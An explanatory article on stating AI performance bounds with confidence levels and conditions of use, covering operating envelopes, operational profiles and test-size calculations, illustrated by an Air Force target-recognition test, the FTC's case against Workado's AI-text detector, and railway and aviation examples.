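# Statistical performance bounds for AI systems and the conditions under which they hold

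## What a performance bound says, and what a single accuracy figure leaves out

A performance bound is a limit on how often an AI system fails, or on another measure of its performance, stated with a confidence level and the conditions of use under which the limit holds. Makers of aircraft and sensors have supplied such limits for decades. AI systems often come with a single accuracy figure instead, such as "95% accurate". Even if that figure is correct, a buyer may learn very little from it about how the system will perform in their own setting.

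### A target-recognition test

In late 2021 Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then the US Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first worked with images from a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile at an angle. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost straight above. The program had performed well under ideal conditions, but on the new data, Simpson said, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time". He was more worried that it "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

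Testers get the 25% by comparing the program's answers with the truth, whereas the 90% is a confidence score that the program produced. Many recognition models attach such a score to each answer, and engineers call a model calibrated when its scores match how often it is right. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that answers with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. The Air Force program's confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 65 percentage points, so an operator who saw only the scores would have had no warning that its answers were usually wrong.

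Later accounts have blurred this. *Problemas en reconocimiento de blancos por parte de la inteligencia artificial*, from the Argentine army's engineering school (Facultad de Ingeniería del Ejército), reports the 90% as the program's performance under good conditions. A 2026 Air Force Times article places the 25% in "real conditions", although Defense One describes a test with changed sensor data and mentions no use in the field.

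Simpson didn't give the number of images, define "accurate", or put a figure on the good initial performance. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so we can't tell from his account which of them caused the drop in accuracy. The case is good evidence that success under one set of conditions need not carry over to another, but weak evidence of how large such drops usually are.

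Simpson blamed the training data, the examples from which a model learns. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator cited by Defense One, calls such a system "brittle" because its training data has too much from one vantage point and too little from the others. The US Army now trains its own target-recognition models on imagery from a range of environments and plans a live flight test in Arizona, according to ExecutiveGov's October 2026 article *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones*. Wider training data may well help, but the article gives no error rates, so a reader cannot judge by how much or where the models still fail.

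### The four parts of a bound

A complete bound has a measure, a limit, a confidence level and a set of conditions. The table compares "95% accurate" with a bound that a supplier might have written for a system like the Air Force's. The numbers in its last column are invented.

| Part | What it settles | In "95% accurate" | In a complete bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | What counts as a failure, and out of which cases | Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right | Share of the missiles present that the system misses |
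| Limit | The worst value the supplier will stand behind | Absent: 95% is a test result | At most 8% |
| Confidence level | How often the method of testing and calculating yields a true limit | Absent | 95% |
| Conditions | Where the limit holds | Absent | One named sensor, oblique view, single missiles, daylight, clear air |

The entries under "conditions" describe the system's operating envelope, which is the set of conditions within which the supplier intends the system to work and claims that the bound holds. The intended use is broader and covers the task, users and setting for which the supplier or buyer wants the system. For example, helping an analyst find missiles is an intended use, while the sensor and viewing angle are part of the operating envelope.

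A bound like the one in the table would have shown the Air Force that nobody had claimed anything about the program's performance on overhead views, although it would not have shown how the program performs on them. The program's own scores included no such warning.

### Which errors the figure counts

A commercial case shows how both the measure and the conditions can cause problems when a supplier advertises one number. Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and claimed it was 98.3% accurate. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the claim was deceptive. According to its complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company had taken a free model that students in Norway had built to detect machine-written academic text. The students trained the model on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and then measured it on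 a test set of cases they had kept out of the training.

Keeping the training and test sets apart matters because a model can do well on its training set by memorising it. The students kept them apart, and their test was sound, but the advertised figure came from testing a different use from that of Workado's customers, who mostly submitted marketing copy and other plain prose. On non-academic text, the students' best accuracy was 74.5%.

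Accuracy also combines two kinds of error, missed AI-written texts and wrongly flagged human ones, which harm different people in different ways. Recall is the share of AI-written texts that the detector catches. Precision is the share of the texts it flags that are actually AI-written. For academic abstracts, Sivesind and Winje (2023), in *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, report an accuracy of 98.2%, a recall of 99.7% and a precision of 96.8%. These figures are consistent with a test set that is half AI-written, and they imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 3.3% of the human abstracts.

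If a journal receives 1,000 abstracts and 100 are AI-written (an invented share), the detector catches nearly all of the 100 but also flags about 30 of the 900 human-written ones. Precision falls from 97% to about 77%, so nearly a quarter of the flagged abstracts are human-written, even though the detector has not changed.

On non-academic text, by contrast, the detector missed almost half of the AI-written passages, with a recall of 53.2% according to the complaint. If that figure and the 74.5% accuracy come from the same test set, and half of that set was AI-written, then misses made up more than 90% of the errors, and the detector correctly classified about 96% of the human-written text. Those results would reassure a student worried about a false accusation more than an editor trying to catch AI-written text.

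The FTC's press release of April 2025 mistakenly called 53% the "accuracy rate" of Workado's detector. In the complaint, that number is the recall. The final order bars Workado from making claims about its detectors' effectiveness without what the FTC calls "competent and reliable evidence".

The failure rate, which is the number of failures divided by the number of cases, is the most convenient measure for most purposes. It equals one minus the accuracy when every wrong answer counts as a failure and all cases have equal weight. A supplier who cares only about misses should say so and divide the number of misses by the number of cases in which there was something to detect.

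### Averages and worst cases

An accuracy figure is an average over whatever cases the testers included. Air Force Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reports that Maven, the Pentagon's targeting and intelligence platform, correctly identifies objects about 60% of the time overall, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate drops below 30%.

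As an invented example, suppose that bad conditions made up a quarter of the test and that the rate in them was exactly 30%. If the overall rate was 60%, the rate in good conditions must have been 70%. A unit that works in bad weather half the time would then average 50%, and a unit in a month of fog would average 30%. The average depends on the operational profile, which is how often each condition occurs in use, so a bound on the average holds only for a stated profile. A bound on the worst case, meaning the least favourable condition inside the envelope or, more strictly, the least favourable single input, also covers the unit in fog. However, the number will look much worse on a data sheet, and a tester needs enough foggy cases to support it.

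An average also leaves out how failures are distributed across tasks. Rabanser and colleagues make this point about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as changing code or managing databases on their own. Suppose two agents each succeed 80% of the time. The first always succeeds on four tasks out of five and always fails on the fifth, while the second has an 80% chance of success on each attempt at any task. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency by taking each task's success rate *p* over repeated runs, computing (2*p* − 1)², and averaging over tasks. The first agent scores 1 and the second 0.36. Users can learn not to give the first agent the task it fails, but they have to check everything the second one does.

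An average also leaves out how serious each failure is. A formatting slip and a deleted file both count as one failed task. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) observes that most agent failures are benign and some are catastrophic. The US Federal Aviation Administration sets a separate target for catastrophic failures of no more than one per billion flight hours, a figure that Rabanser and colleagues cite. An AI supplier can similarly state one bound for all failures and a far lower one for dangerous failures, although supporting the lower bound takes many more test cases.

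### Estimate, confidence bound and proof

Suppose a tester runs a system on 100 cases and counts 5 failures. The best single estimate of the failure rate is 5%, but another 100 cases from the same source might have produced 3 failures, or 8. A confidence bound accounts for this random variation. For 5 failures in 100 cases, the standard exact calculation gives an upper limit of about 10.2% at 95% confidence. For 50 failures in 1,000 cases, the estimate is still 5%, but the upper limit falls to about 6.3%.

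The confidence level describes how reliable the method is. If many testers each drew their own cases and did the same calculation, at least 95% of them would get a limit that is true. The 90% in the Air Force case is unrelated. It was the software's score for its own answers, and a model can produce such scores without anyone having tested it.

The calculation accounts only for sampling error. If the test cases come from the wrong conditions, a larger test gives a tighter limit on the wrong quantity. Testing a million oblique views, for example, would not have shown how well the system performs on overhead ones.

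A formal proof works without sampling. An analyst treats the model as a mathematical object and proves that some property holds for every input in a defined set. For instance, the proof might show that no change of brightness smaller than a given amount, in any of the pixels, can alter the label the model assigns to a particular image. Because the proof covers the whole set, it needs no confidence level, and within that set it is stronger than any test. It does not cover inputs outside the set, and it does not establish that the original label was right. It is also very hard to define "a missile from a different angle" as a set of pixel values, so a proof of this kind would probably not have covered the changes that upset the Air Force program.

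### Where the idea comes from

Engineers routinely state performance bounds together with the conditions under which they hold. An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes and loads within which it can fly safely, and pilots learn its limits. A sensor's specification gives an error and the conditions under which it holds, such as a temperature range. Rabanser and colleagues note that US rules require tests of aviation sensors at extreme temperatures and under turbulence and vibration.

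In *Certifiable Artificial Intelligence Through Data Fusion*, Blasch, Bin and Liu (2021) proposed applying the procedures of design testing and operational testing to AI, to set performance bounds and so "manage expectations of intended use". Their precedents include airworthiness certificates for aircraft, calibration specifications for sensors and driving licences for people. Their process starts with an idea on paper and moves to a design, and testers typically reject the first version. Verification then checks whether the system performs as intended, and validation covers all the operating conditions the developers expect, including the sensors, the environment and the people who work with the system. A system that passes gets a certificate and a published manual with warnings about what it cannot do.

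Blasch and colleagues distinguish three routes to certification:

- *Quantitative bounds* rest on the standard measures of each field, such as the accuracy of object detection in images or the signal-to-noise ratio in signal processing.
- *Qualitative appreciation* concerns the help that the system gives to a person's decision. A heat map over an image, for example, shows the user where the system has recognised an object.
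- *Documentation of use* is the manual that comes with a certified product and sets out its intended use.

A performance bound here combines the numbers from the quantitative route with the conditions that belong in the manual. A number is weak without conditions, as with Workado's 98.3%, and a manual that has no numbers leaves the buyer with nothing to hold the supplier to. The heat map may help a user notice a mistake, but it doesn't limit how many mistakes there will be.

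Blasch and colleagues name measures in their proposal, but they do not set a confidence level or say how many test cases a limit requires, and their small demonstration with fused infrared and visible images does neither. They are clearer that many AI routines, unlike aircraft parts, change as their data change, so a certificate issued at acceptance may describe a model that no longer exists. They also take from the US military's system-safety standard the principle that certification comes with an acceptable level of risk, which they think is useful for AI because training data seldom cover every situation. Somebody then has to decide how much failure is tolerable, and a bound expresses the accepted risk as a number.

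The buyer and supplier first write down the conditions in which the system has to perform. A tester draws cases from those conditions, keeps them from the developers, and counts failures by an agreed definition. The tester then uses the count to calculate a limit on the failure rate at the chosen confidence level. The user gets the limit together with the conditions, so that they can rely on the system only where those conditions hold.

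## Writing down the conditions of use

A tester cannot draw test cases from an intended use such as "warn the driver of a regional train about people and vehicles on the track", because it doesn't specify how dark it may be, how fast the train may run or how close to the rails a person has to stand to trigger a warning. To define an operating envelope, the supplier and buyer choose the relevant parameters, give each one a range, and state how the parameters depend on one another. Engineers in driving, rail and aviation call the result an operational design domain (ODD). Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, call the parameters with their ranges a "taxonomy" and the relations between them an "ontology".

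### An envelope for a railway camera

The table shows a small taxonomy for a camera that detects obstacles near a railway. All its values are invented.

| Parameter | Range inside the envelope | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|
| Line | Regional lines, outside tunnels | Route map |
| Train speed | 0 to 100 km/h | Speedometer |
| Visibility | At least 200 m | Visibility sensor on the train |
| Light | At least 10 lux | Light meter on the train |
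| Rain or snow | Up to 4 mm of water per hour | Weather service |
| Air temperature | −10 to 35 °C | Thermometer |
| Obstacle | Person, car or lorry within 3 m of the track centre | Test staff's record |

A parameter belongs in the table if changing it could plausibly change the failure rate. The last column keeps the ranges testable, because two people who disagree about whether visibility was "good" can still read 200 m off the same sensor.

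Ranges alone allow every combination of values, including some that make no sense for the intended use. Suppose the train brakes at 0.8 m/s². From 100 km/h it needs about 480 m to stop, even if the driver reacts instantly, so a warning at 200 m comes far too late. At 60 km/h the braking distance is about 175 m, so 200 m is enough. The envelope therefore needs a rule that visibility must be at least the braking distance at the current speed. Christensen and colleagues give similar examples, such as a car's minimum turning radius, which depends on its speed.

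Other dependencies describe the world and don't limit the system. For example, it doesn't snow at 25 °C, so a tester who combines every temperature with every kind of weather will waste effort on cases that never occur. Both kinds of rule belong in the ontology, but the snow rule only removes impossible cases from the test plan and doesn't shrink the envelope as the braking rule does.

### Standard and extended conditions in radar

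Radar engineers were writing down conditions like these in the 1990s. MSTAR, a US research programme on moving and stationary targets, aimed to recognise military vehicles in radar images. Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996), in *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, explain that a recogniser that compares new images with stored ones works only for the situations those stored images cover. Its researchers instead favoured software that predicts how a vehicle would look in a new situation, and tested it under "extended operating conditions" chosen to resemble a battlefield. These included other viewing angles, turned turrets, partly hidden vehicles and variation between vehicles of the same type. Keydel and colleagues warn that such changes can greatly change a vehicle's radar signature.

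Researchers still use the MSTAR images, which show ten types of vehicle from all sides, and still separate standard from extended conditions. In the usual standard test, a model trains on images taken at a depression angle of 17° (how steeply the radar looks down) and then classifies images taken at 15°. In the extended tests in *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025), the test images differ more from the training images. In one, the model trains on three vehicle types at 17° and is tested at 15°, 30° and 45°. In another, it trains on four types at 17° and is tested at 30°. A third changes the versions of two vehicles, the BMP2 and the T72.

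Two images taken 2° apart look much alike, so a high standard score is fairly weak evidence about performance at any other angle. Reporting the extended scores separately exposes the kind of weakness that surprised the Air Force when its program moved from oblique to overhead views. However, *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey of the field, reports that researchers have invented so many further "standard" and "extended" set-ups that nobody can compare algorithms directly across them. A buyer who reads "tested under extended operating conditions" therefore still has to ask which angles and vehicle versions were used.

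### Lists drawn up by experts

Driving has gone furthest in standardising the list. In ISO 34503, a standard for automated road vehicles, ISO (2023) defines an ODD as the specific conditions within which a driving system is designed to function. It sorts the conditions under three headings:

- *Scenery elements* do not move from their place. They include zones, lanes, road surfaces, junctions and roadworks.
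- *Environmental conditions* cover temperature, wind, rain, snow, airborne particles, light and radio connectivity.
- *Dynamic elements* are the other road users and the vehicle itself.

Under each heading, the developer states what the ODD includes, what it excludes and what it allows only under a further condition, precisely enough that two readers would draw the same boundaries. The braking rule for the railway camera would be a conditional entry.

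ISO also distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, which is the set of conditions where someone wants to use the system. If a regional line has two tunnels, they belong to the target domain but lie outside the camera's ODD, so the operator has to rely on the driver alone there or buy a different camera. A third term, the current operational domain, covers the conditions around the vehicle at a given moment. The standard defines these terms but doesn't cover test procedures or how to monitor the conditions.

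In aviation, Christensen and colleagues describe the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA's) definition as similar to the one in driving, but extended to any AI-based system and to each machine-learning component inside it. Including components adds a step, because somebody has to work out what the aircraft's conditions, such as rain and altitude, mean for a model's inputs, such as pixels or a row of numbers. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023), Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues point out that engineers understand this step less well than the equivalent steps in conventional aircraft development. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), Werner, Christensen and colleagues add that EASA asks developers for these definitions without telling them how to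 write them, and propose a table format for doing so.

Experts can usually name the parameters and set the outer ranges. They find the dependencies much harder, particularly when weather is involved.

### Envelopes derived from data

Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, derive the envelope from records of past operation. Each record is a point whose coordinates are the parameter values, for example a train's speed and the visibility at one moment.

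1. *Sort the records.* The developer separates records that belong inside the envelope from any that are known to lie outside it, and sets aside some of the inside records for step 5. The software merges near-duplicates among the remaining inside records. The points that are left are the anchor points.
2. *Give each anchor a kernel.* A kernel is a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. Its value at a new point is the affinity, exp(−*d*²/2), where *d* is the distance measured in kernel widths. Where anchors lie close together, the width is √(ln *N*) times the median gap between neighbours, with *N* the number of anchors. For 1,000 anchors that is about 2.6 gaps. Isolated anchors get narrower kernels, because a single record is thin evidence about its surroundings.
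3. *Combine the kernels.* The total affinity of a point is 1 − (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)…(1 − *a*ₙ), where the *a*'s are its affinities to the separate anchors. This formula, known as a noisy-OR, lets several nearby anchors reinforce one another without the total ever passing 1. Affinities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2 combine to 0.8.
4. *Respect the known exclusions.* If a record from outside the envelope scores above a preset cap, the software shrinks the kernel that contributes most to that score, and repeats this until every such record is below the cap.
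5. *Set the threshold.* The developer chooses a false-exclusion budget, which is the share of genuine inside conditions that the method may wrongly leave out. The software scores the records set aside in step 1 and ranks them. With 999 records and a budget of 10%, the threshold is the 100th lowest score. A new point is inside the envelope if its affinity reaches the threshold.

The last step guarantees that a future inside record has at most a 10% probability of falling below the threshold, but only if future records come from the same source as the ones set aside. The same data in any order always produce the same envelope, which helps an inspector reproduce it.

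Christensen and colleagues first tried the method on artificial envelopes with known shapes. They compared it with the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would make around all the points. They measured overlap as the area shared with the true envelope divided by the total area the two shapes cover. For a banana-shaped envelope and 1,000 anchors, the overlap was 0.775 for the method and 0.338 for the hull. For two separate discs, the figures were 0.855 and 0.488. The hull did slightly better on a ring, with 0.898 against 0.892, although its errors lay further from the true boundary.

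In a test with five parameters, a fixed threshold of 0.5 produced an envelope that wrongly included 86% of the points outside the true one. The calibrated threshold did much better. In repeated runs on three artificial envelopes, including the five-parameter one, a 10% budget for false exclusions produced an actual rate of 9.85% to 10.35%. With budgets of 1%, 5% and 10%, the derived envelopes correctly excluded between 93.6% and 99.8% of the outside points. Envelopes with many parameters therefore depend heavily on the calibration step.

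The aviation test used two experimental parts of a collision-avoidance system, a vertical one that advises pilots to climb or descend and a horizontal one that advises them to turn. The vertical part had 622,110 anchors and the horizontal part had 385,925. Earlier work had already defined both envelopes, so the derived ones could be checked using a million sample points. With a 10% budget, more than 99% of the points the method placed inside were inside, but it found only 59% of the inside points for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal part.

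A method can keep to a 10% budget and still miss half of the envelope because the budget weights conditions by how often they appear in the records, while half of the sample points were spread evenly over slightly widened parameter ranges. Those ranges include large areas that the recorded aircraft never entered. Leaving these areas out is cautious, since nobody has data on them.

In a further test, Christensen and colleagues removed a dangerous region from the vertical envelope. In this region, two aircraft are within 300 feet of each other in height and at most 8 seconds from their closest approach. The convex hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of the points in the region. The kernel method accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% once it was given records from the region labeled as outside the envelope.

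An envelope derived from operating records shows where a system has operated, which may include conditions it handles badly. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the envelope includes any unsafe conditions in the records and omits safe ones that were never recorded. If a railway fleet ran for years in fog, the camera's envelope would include fog whether or not the camera could see anything. They also haven't tested what happens when operation drifts away from the recorded data or when some records are mislabelled. They offer the method as support for experts, which seems right, because experts can choose the parameters and rule out known dangers, while the records capture dependencies that nobody could write down by hand.

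### Why ranges are not enough

The kernel method merges repeated records so that the number of times a condition occurred doesn't distort the shape of the envelope. But a bound on an average failure rate requires that number. Wiesbrock (2026) shows why in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, using a classifier that tells cats from dogs. It gets 95% of cats and 85% of dogs right, and the supplier has promised a customer in Germany 90% overall. Two testers each check it on 1,000 pictures.

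| Test set | Cats | Dogs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | 900 | 100 | 94% |
| Second tester | 100 | 900 | 86% |
| German mix | 571 | 429 | 90.7% |

The first tester would accept the classifier and the second would reject it, even though both counted correctly and covered the full range of animals. Germany has roughly three dogs for every four cats, and with that mix the classifier just meets the promised performance. The mix is called the operational profile, and a test set drawn in the same proportions is a representative test set.

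Wiesbrock assumes that cats and dogs appear in the pictures in the same proportions as in the population, an assumption that needs more care than he gives it. Dogs go for walks and many cats stay indoors, so a street camera might capture far more dogs than cats. The classifier's accuracy falls below 90% when dogs make up more than half of the pictures. A profile has to describe the inputs that reach the system, which national statistics may not reflect well.

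Wiesbrock proposes writing down the profile for a whole envelope as a "probabilistically extended ontology". An ordinary ontology divides the envelope into classes, such as "black dog" or "regional line, rain, daylight". The extended one also gives each class a probability. If 3/7 of the pictures show dogs and a third of the dogs are black, then "black dog" gets 1/7. Combinatorial testing, a standard technique for conventional software, picks the combinations about equally often. That is a good way to find bugs, but the average over such a test set is a poor estimate of the average in use.

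Eight parameters with four classes each already give 65,536 combinations, and nobody can look up a frequency for every one. Wiesbrock therefore asks only for the frequency of each parameter on its own and a description of the dependencies, from which an algorithm computes the frequencies of the combinations. In an invented example, it is cold 40% of the time and snows 5% of the time. If the two were independent, warm weather with snow would occur 3% of the time. The rule "no snow when warm" sets that to zero, so the algorithm has to assign the whole 5% to cold weather. Cold weather without snow then gets 35% and warm weather keeps 60%, which preserves both original frequencies.

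Looser dependencies work in a similar way. The modeller might draw a curve of temperature against time of day, and the algorithm searches for the combined probabilities that stay closest to the curve while preserving the separate frequencies. Another setting controls how far the temperature may deviate from the curve.

A tester can then draw cases at random from the model. In Wiesbrock's railway example, a draw might produce a regional line with five sections, the first of which is short and curves left. The software picks an exact length from the interval that "short" stands for, and a simulator turns the description into a scene.

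The envelope can be divided endlessly, since cats can be striped, spotted, plain and so on. Under Wiesbrock's uniformity hypothesis, the modeller should keep dividing until the system is equally likely to fail on any two samples from the same class. If the camera misses people more often at dusk than at noon, "daylight" is too coarse a class. Wiesbrock concedes that no one can do this systematically with realistic resources, and recommends dividing as finely as is practical.

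When test cases are drawn at random from a stated profile, the tester also knows when to stop. Each case counts as a pass or a fail. The parties agree in advance on the highest acceptable failure rate, the confidence level and a margin of error, and the tester uses standard statistics to calculate how many cases to run. After that many cases, the system passes if its observed failure rate is below the acceptable rate by more than the margin. Without a profile, the tester can count the combinations run but cannot estimate the failure rate the customer should expect.

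Old test results can still be used. The first tester's 94% becomes 90.7% when the dog result is given a weight of 3/7 and the cat result 4/7. The converted figure is less precise because almost half of the weight is now on the result from only 100 pictures of dogs. It is about as precise as a result from a representative set a third of the size. The conversion would have been impossible if the tester had photographed no dogs.

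A profile-weighted average can also hide a group that the system serves badly. Wiesbrock imagines a detector that is allowed to miss a person on the track at most once in 100 million cases. It misses people with light skin once in 10 billion cases and people with dark skin twice in 100 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average miss rate is almost exactly the permitted rate, even though people with dark skin are 200 times as likely to be missed. He proposes applying the limit to each group separately and drawing a set of test cases for each.

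The argument for profiles uses the arithmetic of averages, which is sound, but there is less evidence that a modelled profile matches real operation. Wiesbrock reports that in earlier experiments even rough frequency models did clearly better than combinatorial selection, and the AI-LOK research project used a rudimentary railway model to create simulated scenes for testing an obstacle detector. He leaves a detailed trial on a specific AI system, with a comparison against conventional methods, to future work.

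### What a written envelope misses

The table for the railway camera sets a minimum for light but leaves out the position of the sun. A low sun shining straight into the lens may blind the camera on a bright, dry day that meets every condition in the table. ISO accepts that no practical ODD will cover everything that can happen at the place of use, so it wants vehicles to have a fallback manoeuvre. A method that works from records of speed, visibility and temperature doesn't solve this problem, because it cannot distinguish two moments that differ only in the angle of the sun.

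Drawing test cases at random from recordings of real trains on the line helps more, because conditions nobody listed, such as a low sun, then appear about as often as they do in service. They would never appear in scenes built from the written list. A bound from such recordings covers unlisted conditions on average, as long as later operation resembles the period of recording. The failures can also reveal a missing parameter. If most of the misses in the class "dry, daylight" come from the hour before sunset, the class is not uniform, and the sun's position should go into the table.

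Some boundaries are clearly defined but cannot be checked on the train. For example, the camera's envelope covers people, cars and lorries but not cattle. The driver wants the camera to identify the object ahead, so the driver cannot use this boundary to decide when to stop relying on the camera. A r
ainfall limit is also harder to check when the figures come from a weather station 20 km away. The supplier can replace such a condition with one that the train can measure, and add a margin for the difference. If no measurable substitute exists, it is safer to widen the envelope and include the difficult cases in the test, even though the bound will look worse.

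Frequencies can also be wrong, and those of rare conditions are the hardest to estimate. Suppose the camera misses 20% of obstacles in fog and 1% otherwise (invented figures). If the modeller guesses that 1% of obstacles appear in fog, the expected overall failure rate is 1.19%. If the true share is 4%, the rate is 1.76%, about 1.5 times as high. A representative set of 1,000 cases based on the guess would contain only about ten foggy ones, far too few to measure the 20% miss rate.

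Such guesses can easily enter a model unnoticed. If the modeller doesn't specify how often each number of objects of a kind appears in a scene, Wiesbrock's software makes every number equally likely by default. His railway example also leaves out that drivers slow down as they approach a crossing, although an obstacle detector most needs to find slow or stationary cars on the crossing. He presents these as simplifications for a demonstration, but in a real test plan each one would change the result.

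A supplier who is unsure of a frequency can state a range for it and calculate the bound at the unfavourable end. If fog might account for between 1% and 5% of obstacles, the camera's expected failure rate is at most 1.95%. The tester can also run many more foggy cases than the profile requires, report fog separately, and weight the results afterwards. A buyer who knows how often the line is foggy can then weight the foggy results correctly.

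## Computing a bound from test results

Suppose that the railway camera has detected the obstacle in all *n* test cases, and that the tester drew those cases independently and in the proportions of the operational profile. If the camera's true failure rate is *p*, it passes one test with probability 1 − *p* and all *n* with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A camera that fails 1% of the time has about a 37% chance of passing 100 tests out of 100, so that result doesn't rule out a failure rate of 1%.

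For a limit at 95% confidence, the tester looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 1 − confidence

A clean run would be even less likely at any higher failure rate, so the tester reports this *p* as the limit. Taking logarithms gives the number of tests needed for a given limit, *n* = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − *p*). For a limit of 0.2% at 95% confidence, *n* is 1,496.4, so the tester needs 1,497 tests without a failure.

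| Limit on the failure rate | Tests at 95% confidence | At 99% | At 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 917 |
| 0.2% | 1,497 | 2,301 | 4,601 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 9,206 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 | 92,099 |

After *n* clean tests, the 95% limit on *p* is about 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At 99.99% confidence the 3 becomes 9.2, so reaching the same limit takes only about three times as many tests. A limit ten times lower takes ten times as many tests at either confidence level.

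### Counts with failures

The same reasoning works when some tests fail. The one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson upper bound, which dates from 1934, is the failure rate at which *k* or fewer failures in *n* tests would occur with 5% probability. For 8 failures in 1,000 tests, the observed rate is 0.8% and the upper bound is about 1.4%. Many statistics programs print a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, and its upper end is about 1.6%. Both figures are correct, so a data sheet has to label its bound as one-sided or two-sided.

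Each failure increases the number of tests needed to support a given limit. A limit of 0.2% at 95% confidence takes 1,497 tests with no failures, 2,371 with one and about 7,200 with eight. The tester has to choose the number of tests before starting. Suppose the camera fails once in the first 1,497 tests, and the tester carries on to 2,371, sees no more failures and claims 0.2%. Under this procedure, a camera whose true failure rate is exactly 0.2% can pass either with no failures in 1,497 tests or with one in 2,371. Its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%, so the claim no longer has 95% confidence.

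Many evaluators of language models use a shortcut based on the normal distribution. They compute a 95% interval as *r* ± 1.96√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*), where *r* is the observed failure rate and *n* is the number of questions. If the model gets every question right, *r* is zero and the interval has no width, which wrongly implies that even 20 correct answers prove the model never fails. The shortcut is also inaccurate in less extreme cases. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated models with known accuracies on tests of 3 to 100 questions and counted how often the interval contained the true value. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals did so only 92.5% of the time. Intervals from the bootstrap, which resamples the test results many times, were also too narrow.

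Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson score interval, which is a better approximation, or a simple Bayesian interval, and consider Clopper-Pearson too wide. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) also favours Wilson for pass rates and warns against the bootstrap, based on simulations with 15 to 100 cases. This advice is sensible for comparing models, but Clopper-Pearson's extra width seems worth accepting for a limit that somebody will rely on, because the method delivers at least the stated confidence at every true failure rate. Bowyer and colleagues average coverage over accuracies spread evenly from 0 to 100%, whereas most systems on sale are near the top of that range. After 1,497 tests with no failures, the one-sided Wilson limit is 0.18%, slightly lower than the data justify.

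### What very low failure rates cost

The aviation target for catastrophic failures is at most one per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this directly would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini argued more generally in 1993 that some systems need to be so reliable that no feasible amount of failure-free testing alone could give enough confidence in them, as summarised in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020).

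Kalra and Paddock did the calculation for self-driving cars in a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. US drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing at 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse would take 275 million miles without a fatality. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. A single fatality raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. If the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, showing that they are safer by any amount would take about 5 billion miles, and about 43 people would die over that distance.

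According to Zhao and colleagues, Waymo's cars had driven more than 20 million miles autonomously on public roads by 2020, about 7% of the 275 million. The yearly mileage was already increasing. Even 100 million miles without a fatality would support an upper limit of only 3 fatalities per 100 million miles, about 2.7 times the human rate. The miles also have to come from the same software under the same conditions, but developers update their cars while they test them. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes a method for estimating performance situation by situation and treats mileage alone as an impractical way to demonstrate the rates of rare catastrophic events.

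### Adding evidence from before the test

An assessor usually knows something about a system before the road test starts, for instance from simulation, checks on its emergency braking or experience with similar products. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with the test results. The assessor describes their initial uncertainty about the failure rate as a probability distribution, the prior, and updates it with the test results to get the posterior. "95% confidence" then means a 95% probability, given the prior and the data, that the failure rate is below the limit. In classical statistics, it means that the method would give a limit above the true failure rate in at least 95% of repeated tests.

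Few assessors could justify a complete prior, and after a test with no failures the answer depends heavily on the prior's shape. Zhao and colleagues therefore use conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is at or below the engineering target", and a lower limit on the failure rate that no real vehicle could beat. The method then finds which of the priors that fit these statements gives the least confidence in the claim.

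With no failures, the worst prior has a simple form. It puts the assessor's confidence, θ, on a failure rate exactly at the target, ε. The remaining doubt goes just above the limit *p* that the supplier wants to claim, where the car is not good enough but has the best chance of surviving the test. After *n* failure-free miles the confidence in the claim is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

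Zhao and colleagues give an example in which the target is a car 100 times safer than a human driver, and the claim is that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence that the car meets the target needs 69 million fatality-free miles to reach 95% confidence in the claim, a quarter of the distance the classical method requires. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence needs 476 million miles.

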